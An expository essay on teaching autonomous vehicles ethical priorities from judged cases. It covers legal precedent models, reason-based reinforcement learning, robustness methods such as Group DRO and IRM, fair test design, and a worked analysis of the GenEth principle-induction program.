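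Many legal theorists describe the same practice as revising a rule. If the first judge laid down "give way when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk", the second judge changes it to "give way when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, unless a vehicle is close behind". A rule that judges can rewrite whenever they dislike the result hardly binds them, so the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, set two conditions. A later judge may only narrow the rule, and the narrowed rule must still give the original result in the cases that relied on it. The exception for a vehicle behind meets both because there was no such vehicle in the first case. An exception for green signals would fail the second because the signal in the first case was green.

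Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that distinguishing fits badly with the usual understanding of rules. In his view, a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that two apparently distinct models of precedent are equivalent, and argues that courts are best thought of as producing a shared priority order on reasons rather than making and changing rules.

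Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend a stricter view, on which a court must apply an earlier rule wherever it fits unless the court has the authority to overrule it. A car built this way would give way to the pedestrian whatever was behind it, which is easier for pedestrians to predict and, in this case, also the better answer. But the car would also stay stopped when a police officer was holding the pedestrian back and waving traffic through, because the rule has no exception for officers. Choosing between the two views therefore partly means choosing between predictability and the ability to respond to something new.

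### Building up priorities case by case

Canavotto and Horty propose to give machines normative knowledge the way courts build up law. Designers who write ethical rules by hand have to foresee every circumstance that could matter. Training a system on verdicts avoids that work, but the designers may not be able to tell what the system has learned. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) presents a hybrid in which normative information accumulates one decision at a time, from many contributors, in response to particular circumstances. Its example application is a robot childminder.

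One reviewer might decide that the car in the foggy case should give way because of the pedestrian. Another might decide the same, for the same reason, for a car with a vehicle close behind it at a crosswalk with no signal. The system now holds {*q*₁} < {*p*₁} and {*q*₂} < {*p*₁}. If a third reviewer wanted the car to proceed past a pedestrian on a green signal, the system could immediately point out the contradiction. No reviewer has to rank all the factors. The order covers only the combinations that people's decisions settle, so it is not the fixed ranking of duties that Ross rejected.

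The system still cannot settle a case with a pedestrian, a green signal and a vehicle behind. Each opposing factor has been outweighed separately, but nobody has weighed them together. This caution is reasonable in general, because two drawbacks that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. But it means somebody has to judge a great many combinations. With ten factors on each side, there are 1,046,529 combinations with at least one factor from each. A precedent in which one factor outweighed three opposing ones settles 3,584 of them, about a third of one per cent. If the reason was four factors together, the precedent settles 448.

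Reviewers therefore contribute most when they judge cases with many opposing factors and give the shortest reason they believe. If the twenty rainy precedents had the same factors and the same reason, together they would constrain a new case no more than one of them would. In statistical learning, by contrast, the number of examples matters.

Horty is also one of three leaders of the AXAIS project. According to the website of WWTF, a Viennese research fund, the project aims to translate large collections of norms, such as road traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can process and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

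### Agents that acquire reasons from feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by rewarding and punishing its behaviour. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) adds a module that restricts such an agent to actions its reasons support. The module uses another part of Horty's work, a logic of default rules, which hold unless something defeats them.

Their example is a small grid world in which the agent carries a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown if nobody pulls them out. If the agent enters an occupied square on the bridge, it pushes the person there into the water. The agent needs two default rules and a priority between them:

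δ₁: person on the bridge → wait

δ₂: person drowning → rescue

δ₁ < δ₂

The module looks for a set containing exactly those rules whose conditions hold, whose conclusions do not conflict with the rest of the set, and which no higher-priority rule defeats. Suppose someone is drowning and a person on the bridge blocks the way, so the agent cannot both wait and rescue. The set containing only δ₁ fails because δ₂ defeats it. The set containing only δ₂ passes, so the agent must attempt the rescue. The module then blocks every action that is not the first step of some plan for the rescue. If δ₂ did not have priority over δ₁, both sets would pass and the agent would pick one at random.

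The agent learns its rules and priorities from a "moral judge", a person or program that tells it what it should have done and why. If the agent walks past someone who is drowning, the judge says it should have attempted a rescue because a person was in the water, and the agent adds the rule δ₂. A correction after two rules clash can likewise teach it which one takes priority.

Baum and colleagues left the evaluation to later work. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, presents the first implementation and tests it in a simulation of the bridge. The agent learned its reasons from feedback on cases, and its behaviour conformed to the obligations it inferred from them. Dargasz also compared it with a popular alternative that gives agents a separate reward for moral behaviour, and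 judged the results promising. The thesis also reports limitations and discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. That omission is serious on a road, where braking may or may not prevent a collision.

A rule-based program acted as the judge in these tests, so they show that an agent can recover rules somebody has already written down, but not that it can learn from human verdicts, which may be vague or contradictory. Dargasz argues that what the agent learns applies in any context with the same morally relevant facts. That seems right, but the simulation gave the agent those facts, so the tests could not show whether it would recognise them in an unfamiliar scene.

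The agents also generalise further than the reason model allows. If rescue has outweighed two reasons for waiting in separate corrections, and a new case contains both, the default logic defeats each reason individually and the agent goes ahead with the rescue. In the reason model, the combination would stay undecided until somebody had judged it.

Neither logic provides a way to check whether a priority is right. Dargasz writes that an agent that has learned to put rescue first is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes a person off the bridge to reach someone who is drowning. Many people reject pushing someone off a bridge even to save five others, and here the person who falls may drown too. The module would work equally well with the opposite priority.

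### When precedents conflict

Horty's models assume that the precedents are consistent to begin with. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) points out that real collections of legal cases may not be. If one reviewer decided that a pedestrian outweighs a green signal and another decided the reverse, the next case with just those two factors would have a precedent for each outcome.

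Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by recording which court decided each case and when. A higher court's decisions bind lower courts, and some courts must also follow their own earlier decisions. They disregard a precedent if a court with the power to overrule it has done so, or if the court that decided it did so *per incuriam*, in ignorance of an earlier decision that it should have followed.

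The worked example uses a simplified version of the civil courts of England and Wales. Three earlier decisions bear on a new case in the High Court. A Supreme Court decision and a Court of Appeal decision favour the plaintiff, while another Court of Appeal decision favours the defendant. But the Supreme Court has since overruled its own decision, and the Court of Appeal's decision for the plaintiff came after that overruling and conflicted with it. Under the definitions above, only the decision for the defendant still binds, so the High Court must follow it.

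They also prove, using the result model's test of when a precedent applies, that if two precedents with opposite outcomes both apply to a new case, each also applies to the other. The later precedent therefore conflicted with the earlier one as soon as it was decided. This means a designer can check for conflicts as each verdict comes in, before a car meets a case in which they matter.

Ethicists who review road scenes have no equivalent of a supreme court to settle conflicting verdicts. A designer could let a review board overrule individual reviewers, but preferring the later verdict is harder to justify, since the later reviewer may not have known about the earlier case. It is often better to check first whether the list of factors is complete. In the matched pair, one pedestrian is waiting to cross and the other is waiting for a bus. If the list includes "pedestrian at the kerb by a crosswalk"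 but nothing about wanting to cross, the two scenes have identical descriptions and opposite verdicts, so the system registers a contradiction. Adding the missing factor resolves the contradiction and keeps both verdicts, whereas ranking the reviewers would discard a correct one.

### Where the factors come from, and what happens in open cases

That repair depends on a person noticing what is missing. Whoever sets up the reason model must supply its factors and the side each one favours. Baum and colleagues likewise assume that every state of their grid world is labelled with its morally relevant facts, and that the agent already knows which first steps would fulfil each obligation. They leave learning those steps to future work. Identifying the facts is much of the difficulty for a car, which must work out from camera images whether someone means to cross.

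The simple version of the model also treats a factor as either present or absent, but the stopping distances showed that this is too crude for a wet road. Particularists such as Dancy reject the model's further assumption that the direction of each factor can be fixed in advance.

Baum and colleagues' distinction between internal and external justification helps to describe the resulting errors. An action is internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it. If a car has no factor for an approaching ambulance, its decision to stop for the person at the bus stop could be consistent with all its precedents but justified only internally.

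Even with a complete list of factors, most combinations are open until people have judged many cases. "Open" means only that the precedents are compatible with either outcome. In the foggy case with a vehicle close behind, a judge following the model could send the car towards a pedestrian without contradicting the precedent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how judges choose when precedent supports several answers, by appealing to justice, equity, policy or principle. The reason model does not help judges make this choice and only records its outcome.

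A court can take months to decide a case that no precedent settles, but a car may have only a second or two, so its designer has to decide beforehand what it will do. If the car chose at random, as the bridge agents do between unranked obligations, pedestrians could not predict its behaviour. Slowing down and recording the scene for a reviewer is a better default in many places, though slowing down is risky when a vehicle is close behind.

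## What grouping the precedents does to the inference

Before people can settle the open cases, a designer has to choose which scenes to show them. The designer could collect verdicts within the categories engineers already use for road scenes. However, engineers made those categories to study crashes and test vehicles, so two scenes in the same category may still call for opposite verdicts.

### How engineers sort road scenes

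The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, lists 36 "pre-crash scenarios". Each describes how the vehicles were moving and the critical event just before the crash. As Rao, Deosthale and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements Used to Define Driving Scenarios*, 27 of them fall into nine groups: loss of control, road departure, animals, pedestrians, cyclists, lane changes, oncoming vehicles, rear-end crashes and crossing paths. In crash data for 2011 to 2015, these nine groups covered 94% of the fatal crashes in which a car or other light vehicle took the critical action.

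Rao and colleagues begin with a plain description of an encounter, such as joining a highway from a ramp. They then add ranges for speed, rain, road surface and other variables, and finally fix every value so that different testers can run the same test. This is a good way to test whether a car brakes in time, but it has gaps as a basis for moral verdicts. The list classifies pedestrian crashes by whether the vehicle was manoeuvring beforehand, but not by what the pedestrian meant to do. For their own tests, Rao and colleagues put pedestrians, cyclists and animals into one category, although a child and a deer do not have the same claim on a driver. Their example scenarios also leave out police officers directing traffic. Crash databases omit encounters that end safely, such as a car passing a person waiting for a bus.

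In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the list to 322 crashes of automated vehicles in California, recording the weather, road surface, lighting and location of each. About half happened on the approaches to intersections, which is useful for planning tests. The researchers also identified habitual violations and people's expectations of how others would behave as causes of intersection crashes. A moral verdict is more likely to depend on these causes than on the weather, but the researchers needed detailed crash descriptions to find them.

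### A rule that is right in 95 cases out of 100

Suppose a scenario group holds 100 precedents with rain, a wet road and a pedestrian near a crosswalk. In 95 of them the pedestrian is stepping into the road, and the verdict is to stop. In the other five the pedestrian is waiting for a bus, and the verdict is to drive on with care. The rules "stop for any pedestrian" and "stop for a pedestrian entering the road" give the same verdict in 95 cases. A designer might accept the first rule and blame the five exceptions on careless reviewers. But on a street where 60 of every 100 pedestrians are waiting for a bus, that rule is right for only 40 of them.

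Those errors mostly cause delays, but they are more dangerous if the correlation runs the other way. Suppose the precedents come from a bus route, where 95 people are waiting and five are stepping off the kerb. The rule "drive on past people at the kerb" is now right in 95% of cases. On a street outside a school, where 60 of every 100 people step out, it is again right in 40 cases, but this time the car fails to stop for 60 people. Accuracy falls from 95% to 40% under both rules, so a designer needs to count the two kinds of error separately to distinguish delays from collisions.

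A trained network may still follow either rule despite five exceptions, which are logically more than enough to refute it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built small image sets in which a misleading cue matched the right answer 98% of the time. In one, a network had to classify a small square as dark or bright, and the misleading cue was the background's brightness. The 800 training images included eight exceptions of each kind. The network memorised these exceptions but kept using the background to classify new images. It classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on new images with one kind of exception was 1.8%.

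### Why more cases of the same kind do not help

More exceptions would make memorising harder. But if a group contains no exceptions, enlarging it with similar cases achieves nothing. Take the twenty rainy precedents again, and suppose that all of them also happened in daylight on city streets. The rule "give way to a person entering the road" could carry any selection of four extra conditions: rain, a crosswalk, daylight and a city street. That makes 2⁴ = 16 rules, and all of them fit. For any two of these rules, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and a set of precedents *D*, Bayes' theorem gives

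*P*(*h*₁ | *D*) / *P*(*h*₂ | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *h*₁) / *P*(*D* | *h*₂)] × [*P*(*h*₁) / *P*(*h*₂)]

Both rules predict every verdict, so the first ratio on the right is 1 however many precedents there are. The precedents therefore don't change which rule the learner ranks higher.

One precedent from a dry day, with the same verdict, refutes the eight rules that require rain. One from a dry night on a country road with no crosswalk, again with the same verdict, refutes fifteen. A single scene unlike the others can therefore rule out more rules than thousands of similar ones. But if the second precedent had a different verdict, we couldn't tell which of the four changes was responsible.

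*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) contains an extreme case of this problem. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios in which a car could no longer avoid a collision by braking, then trained a system on most of them and tested it on the rest. Under one of their two ethical theories, which they call Kantian, the correct answer was always to stay on course. The system learned to do that, but the researchers point out that a policy that ignored the scene would have done just as well. They treat the result only as a check on their software.

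### When grouping helps

Groups are informative when they differ from one another. If giving way to an exposed person explains the verdicts in rain, in snow and on dry nights, the priority probably does not depend on the weather. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) illustrates the general point with an absurd example, in which a person would believe that Berlin is the capital of France only if the radio, friends, newspapers, encyclopaedias and teachers all said so. The sources also need to be independent. If a designer recorded the rain, snow and dry scenes outside the same school, the groups could agree because of something about the school. The principle should stay the same across groups, but the car's manoeuvre may change because braking takes longer on a wet road.

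Machine learning has turned this idea into training methods. Let *R*(*f*, *g*) stand for the average error of a predictor *f* in group *g*. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the cases together. Worst-group training, usually called Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the error in whichever group does worst:

min over *f* of max over *g* of *R*(*f*, *g*)

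Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for a representation Φ, which determines what the learner keeps from each scene, and a classifier *w* that uses it:

min over Φ, *w* of Σ *R*(*w* ∘ Φ, *g*), where *w* must minimise *R*(*w* ∘ Φ, *g*) in every group *g*

The condition means that no group would be better off with its own classifier. In practice, programmers replace it with a penalty that grows when adjusting the classifier would reduce the error in some group.

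The methods can disagree. Suppose a learner has to predict the verdict, stop or drive on, from two cues. The pedestrian's posture indicates the right verdict in 80% of cases everywhere. Whether there is a bus shelter indicates it in 95% of rainy cases and 85% of dry ones, and the two groups are the same size. Ordinary training makes the learner rely on the shelter, because it is right in 90% of cases overall. In a new town where the shelter is right in only 40% of cases, posture would still be right in 80%.

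IRM should keep posture and reject the shelter, because the shelter deserves different levels of confidence in different groups. Worst-group training prefers the shelter, because its worst score is 85%, compared with 80% for posture. It would prefer posture only if the designer formed groups by combining the shelter with the verdict. One group would then contain only people who step out beside a shelter, and the shelter rule would get all of them wrong.

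*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends worst-group training when the proportions of the groups may change later, and IRM when a misleading correlation varies between groups but the underlying rule stays the same. If the groups are unrelated to the change the system will face, as crash categories could easily be, either method may protect against the wrong thing.

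IRM also needs the misleading cue's reliability to vary between groups. If the shelter had predicted the right answer in 90% of cases in both groups, IRM would have had no basis for dropping it. For this reason, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, builds training groups in which the misleading correlation has different strengths. A designer of road precedents could do the same by collecting rainy scenes both on bus routes and outside schools.

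### How well the methods do

Worst-group training can help a great deal when someone has labelled the misleading cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares it with ordinary training. The tasks include telling waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water, and recognising blond hair when few of the blond people are men. Delzer and Bender applied the method to networks that had already learned a shortcut. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

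| Task and misleading cue | Source | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 90.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | Jo and colleagues | 47.7% | 89.3% |
| Square's brightness, background | Delzer and Bender | 1.8% | 50.3% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour cast | Delzer and Bender | 9.2% | 53.9% |
| Smile, watermark | Delzer and Bender | 7.3% | 4.8% |

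In Delzer and Bender's experiments, worst-group accuracy rose on eight of nine data sets and fell on one, the symmetric version of the smile task. Their validation sets contained only two examples of each rare kind, too few to choose reliably between versions of a model. Jo and colleagues also changed the rare group itself. When the blond men wore no glasses in training but did in the test, the score for worst-group training fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. They did not run ordinary training on that version, so the size of the remaining advantage is unknown. Their own competing method scored 72.1%.

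IRM has a weaker record. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that its most widely used form does not reliably achieve the invariance it aims for. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 study of language inference in which IRM gained little over ordinary training. Mistaken labels can make IRM perform worse, a concern for anyone working with moral verdicts. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) reprints benchmark results with 25% label noise, in which IRM scores below ordinary training in all five comparisons, by 1 to 27 percentage points.

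Worst-group training is also much less attractive when the test groups are entirely new. According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), neither it nor IRM has consistently beaten ordinary training when researchers select models fairly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested both on wildlife photographs and molecular data, and found that they tended to produce more very large errors than ordinary training. These results are compatible with the table, where the test used the same kinds of group as the training but gave the rare ones more weight. A car that meets its first night-time cyclist faces something closer to a new group. None of these experiments involved moral verdicts, so they are only a rough guide to what to expect on the road.

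On six of Delzer and Bender's nine data sets, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop, gave the best average across groups. It makes altered copies of the training images that change the network's answer, and an expert judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the network was relying on something irrelevant, and the copy goes into the training data with its original label. In the experiment, a second network trained on balanced data took the expert's place. On one version of the tissue task, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Still, the overall results suggest that reviewers of road scenes could usefully spend part of their time on altered copies of scenes they have already judged.

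### Three difficulties for learning from cases

Some researchers doubt that a car could learn correct behaviour from cases. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) list three practical difficulties. First, nobody can collect enough good scenarios, particularly since crashes are rare, and no training set covers every possibility. Second, even with enough scenarios, the car would not derive the values or principles behind the right decisions, so it could not apply them in a new situation. Third, it could not explain or justify what it did, which matters when a court has to decide who was at fault.

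The first difficulty is less severe if designers look for scenes where rival rules lead to different decisions instead of recording whatever happens. The third applies mainly to systems like deep neural networks. A system built on Horty's reason model can cite the precedent it followed and the reason attached to that precedent, although the reason may be bad.

Reed and colleagues state the second difficulty too strongly, because Guarini's network learned something like general standards from its 59 cases without anyone supplying them. They are right that the cases do not guarantee this, since sixteen rules can fit the same twenty precedents, but an experiment can test whether a particular system has found the right one. They propose that governments, with input from citizens, define "ethical goal functions" that specify how a car should weigh outcomes. The car would then not have to infer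 the weights, but someone would still need to check that the function gives acceptable answers in unfamiliar scenes.

### Designing a fair test

A search of preprints from June 2024 onwards found no experiment that groups ethical precedents by weather, pedestrians and road condition and then tests transfer. The closest experiment is by Mbrice and colleagues, who trained a system on 160 of their collision scenarios and tested it on the other 40. They built all 200 scenarios from the same codebook and describe no held-out groups. For their second theory, which minimises casualties, the system learned partly from the preferences of two raters and chose the prescribed action in 42.5% of the test cases. It favoured self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded, in about half of the scenarios. With only 40 test cases, the 42.5% figure has a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points.

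A fair test would hold out whole groups. If a researcher instead splits nine groups of 100 scenes at random, with 80% for training, the system will train on about 80 scenes from every group. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a better procedure, although not for ethics. It tests on environments excluded from training and gives every method the same underlying predictor. The researcher should also keep the held-out group out of model selection. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method* divides its target domain into validation and test sets, which can let a designer tune the system on the group that is supposed to be new.

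The held-out groups need to include matched pairs and a second set of pairs whose two scenes differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a coat. The system should earn credit for a matched pair only if it judges both scenes correctly, and its answer should stay the same within each pair in the second set. The following scores assume that each matched pair has one scene where the car should stop and one where it should drive on, and that half of the pairs show a red coat.

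| Rule | Single scenes right | Matched pairs right | Same answer when the coat changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Stop if the coat is red | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Stop if the person is entering the road | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A researcher who scores scenes one at a time can't tell the first three rules apart. The Portland findings are a reason to change the pedestrian's race as well as the coat. A pair of scenes that differ only in rain belongs in the second set only if the car can stop in time on both the wet and the dry road.

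The second set has the advantage that a researcher can use it even where reviewers disagree about the verdict. This type of requirement, which software testers call a metamorphic property, states how two outputs should be related without stating what either should be. *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, by Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, suggests using such properties when there are too few examples, or too much disagreement, for a complete ethical model. It proposes generating scenes in which duties conflict, such as when giving way to an ambulance means damaging another car, and inviting the people affected to object to the results. The paper does not test this framework in an experiment. The framework would use the objections to correct the model, so a researcher would need new scenes for the final test.

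The researcher should run the test once with a correct list of the facts in each scene and once with camera images. Rao and colleagues similarly separate planning from perception by describing scenes to a car's planning software as if its sensors had made no mistakes. A system that passes with the list and fails with the images has probably learned the right priority but can't yet recognise from images when it applies.

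## An experiment that induced a driving principle from six cases

GenEth is a computer program that works out ethical principles from judged cases. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built it to help ethicists write principles for machines that act on their own. An ethicist describes each case to it as a list of numbers, so it uses no camera images. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) show how the program derived a principle for driver assistance from six cases. A journal version of the paper followed in 2018.

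### The medical forerunner

The Andersons accept Ross's view that there are several prima facie duties, none of which always overrides the others. But Ross relied on intuition when duties conflict, and they think this lets people rationalise whatever they want to do. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried to solve this problem for one medical dilemma with a program called MedEthEx. In this dilemma, a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 to 2.

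In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. The worker should accept the refusal because it is fully autonomous. The scoring scheme allows 18 possible cases, and MedEthEx needed four of them to produce a principle that covered the rest. *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview with the Andersons (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), states that principle in words: the worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to prevent harm to any degree, or would severely violate the duty to do good. This fits Ross's view that preventing harm carries more weight than doing good.

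### Scoring a driving case

GenEth does not start with a fixed list of duties. The ethicist names the morally relevant features of each case as it comes up, and records how strongly each feature is present in an action as a whole number. Every feature has a duty attached, either to maximise it or to minimise it. An action is therefore a list of scores, one for each duty. The *duty differential* is the score of one action minus the score of the other:

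Δ*d* = *d*(*a*₁) − *d*(*a*₂)

In the driving example, the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car can take control or leave the driver in control. The five duties are to maximise prevention of collisions, staying in the lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to people. The scores below are in that order.

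In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control has scores of (1, −1, −1, 0, 0), and leaving the driver in control has scores of (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Either way the car avoids the object and leaves its lane, so the only difference is that taking control overrides the driver. The right action is to leave the driver in control, and subtracting the scores for taking control from the scores for this action gives (0, 0, 2, 0, 0).

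In case 2, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and this time the car should take control. The scores are (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) for taking control and (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) for leaving the driver in control, so the differentials are (0, 2, −2, 0, 0).

Each case also supplies a negative case, which is the same comparison with the wrong action put first. Its differentials have the opposite signs.

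### Raising the bounds

To find a principle, GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that looks for logical rules that hold for every positive example and for no negative one. Its rules consist of clauses, and each clause sets lower bounds on the differentials. An action is preferable to another if its differentials meet all the bounds in at least one clause:

*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) ← (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ)

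GenEth begins with one clause whose bounds are all as low as possible. This clause covers everything, so under it every action is preferable to every other. GenEth then raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative case. If the clause no longer covers some of the positive cases, GenEth adds another clause with the lowest bounds and raises them in the same way. It repeats this until the clauses together cover all the positive cases.

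Case 1 involves only the first three duties, and their differentials can range from −2 to 2, so the starting clause is (−2, −2, −2). This clause covers both the positive case (0, 0, 2) and the negative case (0, 0, −2). Raising the autonomy bound to −1 excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one. At this stage the principle accepts any action that is at most one degree worse for the driver's autonomy.

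Case 2 shows that this is too simple. The right action has an autonomy differential of −2, so the principle rejects it, and it accepts the wrong action instead. GenEth excludes the wrong action by also requiring a lane differential of at least −1. It then adds a clause for the right action, with a lane bound of 1. A lane bound of 0 would be too low, because it would let the negative version of case 1 back in. The principle after two cases is

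(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

### Six cases and five clauses

The full set of cases is below. The differentials compare the right action with the wrong one.

| Case | Scene | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Driver drifts in and out of the lane, nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
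| 3 | Driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | Driver starts braking for a hay bale, cannot change lanes, and a vehicle close behind would hit the car | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | Driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | Person ahead, driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

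From these, GenEth derived a principle with five clauses. An action is preferable if it meets any of them:

- Lane clause: Δlane ≥ 1
- Collision clause: Δcollision ≥ 1
- Harm clause: Δharm ≥ 1
- Speed clause: Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1
- Autonomy clause: Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1, Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1

The speed clause lets the car restrain the reckless driver in case 5, but its harm bound stops the car from slowing the driver in case 3. The autonomy clause covers case 1. An engineer can trace each clause to the case that made it necessary, and the car could cite the clause and the case as its reasons for acting. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe the principle as dividing a space with one dimension per duty into regions where one action or the other is preferable.

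### How a contradiction adds detail

When two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in some way that the scores leave out. The ethicist can record the difference by adding a feature or by widening the range of scores for an existing one.

Cases 3 and 5 show how this could happen. If an ethicist had scored both drivers on autonomy and speed alone, and had given both kinds of speeding the same score, the program could not distinguish the two cases, yet the car should restrain only one of the drivers. The ethicist could fix this by adding the duty to prevent harm, which favours the trip to hospital, or by recording that the reckless driver is going much faster. The published scores include both differences.

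Either difference would separate the two cases, but they lead to different principles. Suppose a driver is slightly over the limit with nobody in danger, and the speeding is scored at the same level as in case 3. The differentials for taking control are (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), so under the published speed clause the car should take over. Changing the speed clause to Δspeed ≥ 3 and lowering the speed bound in the autonomy clause from −1 to −3 still gives the right verdict in all six cases, but the car no longer takes control from this driver. The six verdicts cannot show which version is right, for the same reason that the twenty rainy precedents could not show why the car should give way.

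GenEth can detect a contradiction only if someone enters both cases. An ethicist who entered the case of the pedestrian waiting to cross, but not the one waiting for a bus, would get no warning.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate the principles, Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists, in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's, and most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question. Disagreements were most common over refused treatments, where the Andersons think a machine is least likely to act alone.

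One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Without that person, agreement is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which the principle must get right by construction. Those questions still test whether other experts share the training verdicts, but not whether the principle transfers to new cases.

Six of the eight driving questions repeated the six training cases. The two new ones concerned a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit and a driver, alone in the car, who starts to brake for a hay bale. The hay-bale question nearly matches case 4 but leaves out the vehicle behind, which was the reason to take control in case 4. That is a good kind of question, but two questions can't show much about how a driving principle transfers, and neither involves a conflict between safety duties.

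The Andersons expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features. It probably would, but the test would also become easier to pass. An ethicist who disagrees may have noticed a consideration missing from GenEth's list, and ethicists are less likely to notice such considerations when the wording directs their attention to the listed features.

### A swerve to avoid a person

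In the six cases, the duties to stay in the lane, prevent a collision and prevent harm never conflict. The cases show that each can outweigh the driver's autonomy, but not how to rank the three. The principle's clause for each of these duties has a single condition, so an action is preferable if it does better than the alternative by even one degree on any of them, however it compares on the others.

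The following example, including its scores, is new and does not come from the GenEth paper. A person steps into the road, and the driver swerves out of the lane to miss them. If the car took control, it would stay in the lane and hit the person.

| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
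| Differential for taking control | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

The principle ranks taking control above leaving the driver in control, and also the reverse. The lane differential is 2, so the lane clause makes taking control preferable. In the other direction, the collision differential is 2 and the harm differential is 4, so the collision and harm clauses make leaving the driver in control preferable.

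*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) covers this situation in its formal definitions. If different clauses rank each action above the other, neither is ethically preferable, and the principle gives no justification for choosing one over the other. Michael Anderson says in *Towards Moral Machines* that when competing duties are very closely tied, the machine can pick either action once time runs out. That is reasonable when the two actions are about equally good, but here one of them has the car hit a person in order to stay in its lane.

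Ties of this kind are common under the published principle. In all six cases, taking control has an autonomy differential of −2 relative to leaving the driver in control. With that value fixed, the other four differentials can take 3,645 combinations within the ranges set by the cases. In 2,575 of them, or 71%, the principle ranks each action above the other. This figure shows how much the six cases leave undecided, but it is not an error rate, because many of these combinations would rarely or never occur on a road.

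Anderson and Anderson accept that a principle derived from so few cases covers only part of what a driver-assistance system must do, and they expect more cases to refine it. Adding the swerve, with the verdict that the car should leave the driver in control, does help. The collision and harm clauses already cover the right action, so GenEth only has to stop the lane clause from covering the wrong one. It could do this by changing the lane clause to

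Δlane ≥ 1 and Δcollision ≥ −1

or to

Δlane ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −3

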